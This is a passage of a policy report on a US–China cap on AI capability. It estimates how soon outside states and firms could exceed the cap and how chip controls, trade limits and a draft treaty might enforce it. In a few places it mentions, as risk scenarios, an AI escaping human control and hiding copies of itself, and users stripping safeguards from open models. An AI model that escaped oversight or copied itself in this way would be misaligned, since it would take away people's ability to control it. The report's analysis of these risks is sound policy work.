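A government confident of winning has little reason to accept a cap. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, a cap that leaves outsiders a 10 per cent chance is worse for it than no cap, whatever the value of *L*. Bessent told CNBC that "obviously the U.S. is ahead".

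The calculation leaves out the option of withdrawing when an outsider gets close. That option makes a cap easier to accept but less likely to last, and it helps a party only if that party can catch up after leaving. Substitutes such as running more copies of permitted models or training specialised ones for cyber defence would help the parties stay. Bessent seems to think such substitutes are not good enough, because he says the best defence against dangerous foreign models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

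### A cap meant to prevent a common disaster

A government might instead want a cap because it thinks a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control or help someone make a weapon that kills millions of people. The cap then benefits each party by lowering the chance of disaster, and an outsider that exceeds it directly reduces that benefit. China's missiles, by contrast, did not reduce the protection that the INF Treaty gave Europe against Russian missiles.

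Such a cap can fail without either party leaving, if an outsider builds a system that exceeds it. If a system this capable is dangerous whoever builds it, building another only adds to the danger, so both governments might keep to the cap even though it no longer protects them.

How much protection the cap loses depends on how likely each developer over the line is to cause a disaster. The table assumes that every developer has the same, independent chance of causing one, and that without a cap the United States and China would both cross the line, each counting as one developer.

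| Chance that one developer causes a disaster | Outsiders over the line | Risk with the cap | Risk without the cap | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 19% | 19 |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 27% | 17 |
| 10% | 5 | 41% | 52% | 11 |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 99% | 99 |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 9.9 |

If a system over the line has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the cap keeps most of its value after one outsider crosses the line, but at 90 per cent it loses nine tenths. The claim that a single outsider can defeat the cap's purpose therefore depends on such a system being very likely to cause a disaster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the draft AI treaty mentioned earlier, accepts that premise. Even then, a cap would delay the disaster until an outsider crossed the line, and the parties could use that time to look for ways to control such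 systems.

The claim also assumes that the harm would spread across borders, as an engineered virus would, that the parties couldn't defend themselves with the models the cap allows, and that they know roughly where the danger begins. If they set the cap too high, they could cause the disaster themselves while complying with it. If they set it well below the dangerous level, an outsider could exceed it without doing any harm, and the parties might wrongly conclude that the cap had failed.

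Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave some support to the premise about control when he wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. But he was describing a system far beyond today's most advanced AI. VOA reported that he called for AI that gives people more autonomy, and its account does not mention a cap.

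If Bessent is right about the best defence, the parties would not be helpless. His argument is plausible for cyberattacks, since a company can use a stronger model to find weaknesses and then repair them. In the spring the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses before more capable models became widespread. The work had a drawback, and Bessent blamed bank outages in November on a faulty security patch at J.P. Morgan. It is harder to see how a stronger model would protect people from a virus that was already spreading, or from an AI system that had escaped and was hiding copies of itself.

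The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", doubt the premises more broadly. They argue that what a system can do in the world depends on the access people give it, and that developers can keep control by familiar means such as restricting permissions and monitoring. They would rather strengthen society's defences than try to stop capability from spreading, partly because they think trying to stop it concentrates power. Stronger defences would work against outsiders and parties alike. But they take time to build, and in the spring Bessent expected sudden "step function" gains from several companies' models.

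The two governments might also accept the same cap for different reasons. Suppose China mainly fears an accident, the United States mainly fears China, and each developer that exceeds the cap has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If an outsider exceeds it, the risk rises from zero to 10 per cent. The United States then leaves the agreement to avoid falling behind, and China follows. With all three over the cap, the risk is 27 per cent, so the two powers' reaction has added 17 percentage points, compared with the outsider's 10.

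## How soon other states and firms could pass an AI limit set by two powers

A cap on AI capability would be most useful to Washington and Beijing while nobody else could exceed it. In early 2026 the best models that developers in other countries had built themselves were probably more than a year behind the best American ones, but anyone could download Chinese models that were only months behind. How long a cap would last depends largely on how much those models, and the methods used to build them, would help others exceed it.

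### Who would be outside

Most frontier models come from companies that one of the two governments could bind by law. The United States could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China could bind DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The outsiders are firms and state-backed projects in other countries, such as Mistral in France, the Fraunhofer research institutes' Soofi model in Germany, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which built the Falcon models. South Korea, Japan, India and Saudi Arabia are also planning large AI data centres.

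None of these is close to the frontier. *Who is winning the AI race*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds no European model near the top of the rankings and calls Mistral and Soofi "mid-tier at best". The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, scores 121 and the Emirati Falcon-40B, from 2023, scores 104, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159 in April 2026.

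Mistral has released newer models but has fallen further behind the frontier. Its scores, converted into months of frontier progress, put it less than five months behind in July 2024 and about 18 months behind in February 2026. Part of the change may come from patchy testing, since Epoch's table lists a Mistral model from August 2025 without a score. This lag would matter less under a cap, because even a slow follower would eventually catch up if the two leaders stopped.

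The outsiders also have much less hardware. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and counts the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

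Some of that 18 per cent belongs to American companies with data centres abroad. By Epoch AI's count, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The outsiders' share of frontier training is even smaller. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database up to August 2026, shows the United States and China with nearly all of it.

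Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, expects Europe to have slightly more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2031 and other countries outside the two powers about 11 per cent. So the outsiders would roughly keep their present share of a total that grows more than tenfold. The forecast lists these announced projects of a gigawatt or more outside Europe (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor):

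| Country | Announced capacity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

Companies often announce more than they build. Much of this capacity may also serve American customers, so it is a better measure of what an outsider could use if its government took control of the sites than of what Mistral or Falcon's makers can use today.

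### Ways to catch up

An outsider can buy or rent more chips, or find training methods that need fewer of them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better methods. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so poorer developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given amount of compute produces a better model, so rich developers move further ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for training data.

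In their example, the developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first, and by the time a smaller one reaches it, the large developer already has something better. If the capability is dangerous, the leader therefore has time to prepare a defence with its stronger model. A cap would remove much of that protection. The access effect would still bring outsiders closer to the limit, while the two leaders, already at the limit, would have promised not to use the performance effect to stay ahead.

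The other routes rely on someone else's model. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or adapt it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released such models. Developers cannot withdraw these models after release, and users can often remove the safeguards. The Chinese government could forbid new releases above a cap, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

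Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time, answered 62.1 per cent correctly, but one with 1.5 billion answered only 33.8 per cent. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

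Anson Ho of Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but by less than tenfold. A company can slow distillation by keeping its best models to itself or offering them only to chosen customers. Stealing the weights is harder but would give the thief the whole model at once, with no loss of quality.

These three ways of copying can bring an outsider up to the cap, but not past it unless a party trained a stronger model before the agreement or secretly afterwards. Otherwise, there is no stronger model to download, imitate or steal, and an outsider that wants to go beyond the cap has to use its own chips and, increasingly, its own ideas.

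### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on followers comes from open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the top-scoring open model and found the last date when the frontier was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index.

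This method understates the lag because it counts a near-tie as having caught up. If the open model's score must be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. Six or seven months is therefore probably the better figure for general capability.

The true gap may be even wider. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to score well on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the newsletter Interconnects objects that standard tests run models in a simple set-up, without the coding tools they train with. That could distort the comparison in either direction.

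For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag between open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 separate tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from November 2025.

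AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer tests of that kind. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. It declines to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months.

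All these figures measure how long ago a leader was at the follower's current level. The follower can take much longer than that to catch up to where the leader is now. In June 2026, for example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, while the best closed model scored 60. If the leaders had stopped that day, GLM's makers would have had to gain nine points to catch up, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long that would take.

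The companies behind these open models are also mostly Chinese, so much of the measured lag is that of a party to the agreement, not an outsider. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That lag matters for whether Beijing would accept a cap at the American level, but the cap would bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The open-weight lag shows how soon an outsider can obtain a model that is nearly at the frontier, while Mistral's 18-month lag is a better guide to how soon an outsider can build one.

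Any useful cap has to be above the level that open models have already reached. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. A cap at GPT-5's level would therefore have failed before the two governments signed it.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Estimates of the access effect differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found, using data from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. The institute's leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

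For each level on a general index, the post identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

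A range this wide gives little guidance, but there are reasons to think its middle is too high for an outsider while a cap is in force. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the full version of the post, argued that newer models look better partly because their developers optimize for the tests. Newer models also often use more compute to answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. Most importantly, the followers in this period could copy leaders who kept advancing.

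Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence suggests the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by several times a year, possibly by ten times or more. However, changing some statistical assumptions can alter an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data instead of better algorithms. An outsider could get some of that data by distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leaders' models, as long as the leaders kept selling access to them.

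### An estimate in years

These rates give a rough forecast. Let *G* be the gap, meaning how many times more compute it takes to reach the cap than the outsider now uses for a training run. Its compute grows by a factor *c* each year. Better methods make each unit of compute go further by a factor *e*, so in effect its compute grows *c* × *e* times a year. It reaches the cap when (*c* × *e*)^*t* = *G*, so the time in years is

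*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*c* × *e*)

Epoch's table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations and Mixtral 8x22B at 2.3 × 10^24, so the gap would be about 29-fold if the cap were set at GPT-5's level. If it were set at the 5 × 10^26 operations of xAI's Grok 4, the gap would be about 220-fold. All three operation counts are speculative and old. Mistral has probably trained larger models since 2024, which would narrow the gap, and the leaders have moved on since 2025, which would widen it.

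| Growth in outsider's compute a year | Gain in efficiency a year | 30-fold gap | 220-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 2× | 6× | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 2× | 20× | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2× | 1.5× | 5.8 years | 9.2 years |

It is reasonable to guess that compute will double each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will rise from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. That means electricity capacity would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and computing power would grow faster because newer chips do more computing per watt.

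The last row assumes that the two powers restrict chip sales and that their companies stop publishing their methods. Growth of 1.2 times a year is plausible even without restrictions, because the same forecast puts world capacity growth at only 1.25 times a year by 2031, when chip factories can no longer keep up.

Uncertainty about the size of the gap affects the time less than the growth rates do. In the first row, widening the gap from 30-fold to 220-fold adds about a year, while the time triples from the first row to the last.

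The formula gives too short a time for Mistral and too long a time for Moonshot. Starting from Mixtral in April 2024 and using the rates in the first row, it predicts that Mistral would reach GPT-5's level around March 2026. In February 2026 Mistral was about where the frontier had been in August 2024, a year before GPT-5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the compute. The formula would have predicted well over a year. How soon an outsider could pass the limit therefore depends heavily on what kind of company it is, and none of today's outsiders has performed like Moonshot.

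The formula also assumes a cap on capability. If the cap were a fixed amount of training compute, better methods would not help an outsider reach it. With a 30-fold gap and compute that doubles every year, the outsider would take 4.9 years to pass the cap instead of 1.9. The drawback is that such a cap would allow more capable models as methods improve.

Downloading a model does little to close the compute gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, so an outsider that started from it would still have to add about 5.6 × 10^25 to match GPT-5's total. That is 24 times what Mixtral took to train, compared with 29 times for an outsider starting from scratch. The download would help more if kinds of training that use less compute, such as practice on difficult problems, could make a finished model more capable.

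### Whether the hardware is already there

Outsiders may have the chips for larger training runs, despite the 30-fold gap in past ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit of measurement. If 18 per cent of that is outside the United States and China, outsiders have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s.

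An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the earlier training example, so fewer than 8,000 of them, running at full speed for 100 days, could do as much computing as GPT-5's training took. Real training runs leave much of a chip's capacity unused, so a more realistic number might be 23,000, which is still less than 1 per cent of the outsiders' total. Matching Grok 4's training would take about 6 per cent.

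So a government in Europe or the Gulf that was determined to pass a cap at that level might not need to wait for more hardware. But it would have to bring scattered chips under one developer's control, and many of them belong to American companies that Washington could order not to help. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a great deal of compute worldwide is also outside the top companies.

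The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments that determine how to do that run. Anson Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) spend far more on experiments than on final training, even though they can copy ideas from the leaders. An outsider that could afford GPT-5's final run might still be unable to afford the research needed to make it succeed.

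### What would speed outsiders up or slow them down

The formula leaves out talent, probably the main reason that Moonshot has outdone Mistral with limited compute. Leading American companies pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for prices. A cap could weaken that advantage, because researchers at OpenAI or Moonshot who wanted to build stronger systems would have a reason to move to a country where they still could. A wealthy Gulf state could offer them both chips and salaries.

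A cap might also redirect investment. If the two powers limited their own companies, the first firm elsewhere to sell a better model would have no rivals at the top of the market, so investors who now back American laboratories would have a reason to fund it. American shale producers benefited from OPEC's limits on output in much the same way. But the capped companies could still sell permitted models very cheaply, and an outsider would need years of spending before it had a better one to offer. Investors would also have to believe the cap would last, because if the two powers abandoned it, their companies could soon overtake the newcomer.

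Test-time compute, the computing power used when a model is run, makes the limit less clear. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer or if many copies work together, so an outsider with a model just below the cap could get results above it by using more compute on each task. As long as the cap limits training and not use, this favours the parties, who could do far more of it because they have more than four fifths of the world's AI hardware between them.

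The largest uncertainty is whether followers would slow down once the leaders stopped. Followers learn from leaders what is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Beyond the cap, outsiders would have no leader to show them which ideas work.

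Outsiders may also find it hard to discover such ideas themselves. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past advances by a University of Chicago team, published by Epoch AI, found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers could not simply try them on small models and scale them up. This puts a developer with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute at a disadvantage, though the disadvantage would shrink as the developer bought more chips.

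However, the leaders might not really stop. A cap on capability would still let their researchers look for cheaper ways to build the models it allows, and the leaders would have strong commercial reasons to pursue this. Outsiders could use that work to exceed the cap if it were published or if people who knew it changed jobs. The slow efficiency rate in the last row of the table therefore requires the leaders to keep their methods secret as well as show restraint.

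If followers do slow down once they reach the cap, pulling ahead would be slower than catching up. Suppose an outsider starts 30-fold behind and copies its way to the cap at the rates in the second row, which takes 1.4 years. Its compute then still doubles every year, but its methods improve only 1.5 times a year because it has nobody left to copy. It would need another 2.1 years to build a model that takes ten times as much effective compute as the cap allows. The parties would have about three and a half years in all, and during the last two they could observe an outsider that had already caught up with them.

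## What the United States and China could do about states and firms outside an agreement

If only the United States and China observed an AI cap, it would last until someone else exceeded it. The previous section's estimates of when that would happen ranged from about one year to nine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect it to take "a couple of years" unless the two powers enforce the limit worldwide. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty for enforcing the limit worldwide. The two governments could jointly pressure other countries, cut off their supply of chips, persuade them to join, or raise the cap as outsiders approach it.

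### Joint pressure on other states

The United States and the Soviet Union held other countries back from nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain how. Some scholars had described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a cartel in which the superpowers forced everyone else to comply, while others saw a grand bargain that countries joined willingly. The paper argues that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary support. Forcing every country to comply would have demanded too much of the superpowers, but a purely voluntary bargain would have failed because a few countries wanted the bomb whatever others did. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied because they expected the superpowers to deal with the exceptions.

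The superpowers also had to act together, because the Soviet side would have gained if Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow let its own arm. Both had earlier helped allies with nuclear technology. According to Coe and Vaynman, they began to cooperate after France and China got the bomb and became much harder to manage.

Their evidence comes partly from records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules, which fitted the model. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that more than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only four besides the five the treaty recognises have them.

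The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive. In a review introduced by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, not China, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could by then destroy the other. If he is right, the precedent is less encouraging for AI, since Washington and Beijing do not yet seem to fear AI as they feared nuclear war.

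Joint pressure failed with three of the four other nuclear powers. India and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

In the last two cases, a large power had a reason to tolerate the programme. Washington wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, then the US defence secretary, said that his government still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being". China fears that too much pressure could bring down the North Korean government and send refugees across the border. It helped impose sanctions but has called for easing them since 2018, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear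 Cooperation*. Russia now also opposes pressure on North Korea because it buys North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. Kaplow (2015) finds that the punishing state nearly always decides for itself whether to enforce the rules, which helps explain why some violators escape punishment.

The states likely to stay outside an AI agreement are mostly friends of the United States, such as France, Germany, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Washington would therefore have to do most of the work of restraining them, and Beijing would need to be confident that a French or Emirati laboratory was not doing what OpenAI had promised not to do. Beijing's main contribution would be to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of models above the cap. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asks whether China would want to cooperate in this way as the Soviet Union did.

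A cap would at least be fairer than the NPT, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire them. The United States and China would observe the same limit they wanted others to accept, although they would start closer to it.

A record like the NPT's would probably be good enough for a cap meant to limit rivalry, since a few late outsiders with weaker models would not upset the balance much. It would be poor for a cap meant to prevent a common disaster. If each developer over the line has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, as assumed earlier, four outsiders would bring the risk to 34 per cent. Scher and colleagues think even one such outsider is too many, so their draft goes further than the NPT and requires each party to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop a non-party.

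### Control of the chips

Few companies can make the chips that advanced AI needs. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Two or three companies, led by South Korean ones, dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools.

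The United States and China cannot enforce a chip blockade on their own. They would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to take part from the start, or at least to comply.

The MIRI draft would track each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. The draft would require approval for training runs starting at 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week, and ban runs above 10^24, which would take them about two years to reach.

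The draft offers access to chips as a reason to join. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while non-members could buy neither chips nor chipmaking equipment. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors could see how they used it.

Taiwan is the most awkward case, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. It is not a party but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

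Countries have jointly withheld technology from others before. During the Cold War, Western countries kept arms, nuclear materials and semiconductors from the Communist bloc, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group still restricts nuclear exports. The United States has also claimed authority over companies that never agreed to its rules. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes American rules of December 2024 that cover foreign-made chip-making tools containing any American chip, with a presumption that every such tool contains one. This gives the United States some control over Dutch and Japanese exports, as long as toolmakers there cannot easily replace American parts.

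The American rules of November 2026 extend this control to the use of chips after sale. The Commerce Department issued them at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. The table draws on Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

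| Who receives the chips | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| A data centre anywhere that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power | A licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly |
| Buyers in the United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless only pre-approved companies take part |
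| Companies that design advanced chips and have others make them | A licence, unless the designer has approved or authorised status |

The amount set by the rule equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, that many chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit on training in about two weeks but would need nearly three years to match GPT-5's training. So the rule targets China's largest projects and does not limit what a French company may train for itself.

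It does, however, create many of the tools that a joint blockade would need. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and Katten says that if the data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes that the suppliers know of a forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need American permission if their use changes. Washington has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. With these powers, the United States could track an outsider's training runs as well as China's, if the outsider used American technology.

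But the powers exist to hold China back, and China has responded by developing its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own. He said they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times), though he has an interest in saying that the controls work. Even if he is right, each refusal gives Chinese chip-makers more customers at home. Once their chips are good enough to sell abroad, an outsider can buy from them, and a blockade will work only with Beijing's help.

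Washington would then need Beijing's help to enforce controls on others while using the same controls against China. It could offer to lift some of its controls on China in return, but Bessent thinks China is talking at all because the United States is ahead, and more chips for China would reduce that lead.

The MIRI draft lets China, as a party, buy AI chips freely. Purchases of chip-making machines would need the agreement of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China, but China could also block a Dutch machine ordered by an American factory. Congress seems very unlikely to accept this.

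Chips that stop working without renewed permission might ease the problem, because a seller could supply them to China or a third country without losing control of them. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several governments must approve each renewal. They estimate that chip security good enough to resist a capable state is two to five years away.

### Trade limits and wider membership

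The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for using trade to draw outsiders into an agreement. It took effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year and later stop exporting to them. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country eventually ratified.

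In Barrett's five-state example from earlier in this report, a state's payoff is exactly 1 higher if it stays out, however many others have joined. A trade penalty slightly larger than 1 for staying out therefore makes joining the better choice.

Under the minimum-participation rule, the agreement takes effect only when all five states join, so a state that refuses gets nothing because nobody cooperates. But the other four would net 8 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the rule. In the Montreal Protocol, the threshold mainly assured early members that they would not carry the cost alone, and the trade limits did more to bring in the rest.

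A country would give up more by joining an AI agreement than it did by joining the ozone treaty. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so the phase-out was cheap for most countries. Nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model, and an outsider might expect to earn far more from one than it would lose in trade. A ban on chip sales to outsiders would also cost the sellers money, so the United States, where Nvidia is based, might be less keen on it than countries that make no chips.

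Most countries have no plans to build a frontier model and would probably join an agreement in exchange for chips. France, India or the United Arab Emirates would want more, perhaps a say in the rules.

Other states that joined would get little say under the MIRI draft as written. The United States and China could amend the agreement for all members by agreeing between themselves, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. Any member's training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Mistral used about 2.3 × 10^24 operations to train Mixtral 8x22B. If France joined, the draft would ban Mistral from repeating that run, and the company would need permission from its main competitors' governments to train a model with a tenth as much compute.

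Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can act quickly. They accept that strong countries will join only if joining serves their interests, and they leave open who else might get a seat. Countries that control bottlenecks in chip production would have the best claim to one, since the Netherlands or South Korea could make the blockade fail by staying out.

The United States has already made rules that affect middle powers, countries with influence but less strength than the United States or China. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to wartime rationing and lists India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates among the countries that faced national caps. Washington never enforced the rule and formally scrapped it in November 2026, but its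 replacement also divides countries into groups. Holland & Knight notes that designers of advanced chips based in Israel cannot get "authorised" status.

At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together, arguing that countries left out of decisions end up harmed by them. He wanted Canada to work on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies.

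Other proposals offer wider participation. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue that August. But none of these would limit what anyone can build. For now, middle powers can either take part in forums that give them a voice but set no limits, or accept a limit over which they would have little influence.

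More members would also mean more vetoes. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a middle course, an agreement among China and the members of NATO. That would include the Netherlands, where ASML builds its chipmaking machines, but leave out Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. He has to assume that an outsider could still acquire enough chips to reach the limit, and his choice of members makes this more likely.

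### A limit that moves

The parties could also raise the cap when an outsider came close to it, as the naval powers raised their limits in 1938. Finke proposes raising a compute cap in steps, but only when the parties have made more capable AI safe enough. To deal with outsiders, he would instead let a party withdraw on four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre. A party could then leave when an outsider started building and still keep its lead. The MIRI draft's twelve-month notice period would be too slow for this, but it is meant to stop members from leaving to race.

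Finke also thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which would let a party leave even without a withdrawal clause. This is doubtful because the Vienna Convention sets strict tests for such a change.

Raising the cap would disrupt the agreement less than withdrawal, since inspections and the remaining limits would stay in place. Suppose the parties keep the cap at ten times the compute of the largest training run by any outsider, and outsiders double their compute every year. The cap would rise eightfold in three years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute at the frontier was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold in three years. So the cap would still slow the leaders considerably, and an outsider would know that it could not take the lead just by spending more.

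Such a rule would suit a cap meant to limit rivalry, because both parties care mainly about their position relative to each other and to anyone catching up. They would still argue about each increase. The country with the better laboratories would reach a higher cap first, so it would have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.

Large AI projects outside an agreement should be easier to detect than Japan's battleships were. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, and a training run on the scale of GPT-5's would realistically need more than 20,000. But satellites cannot detect a better training method, and outsiders may catch up that way.

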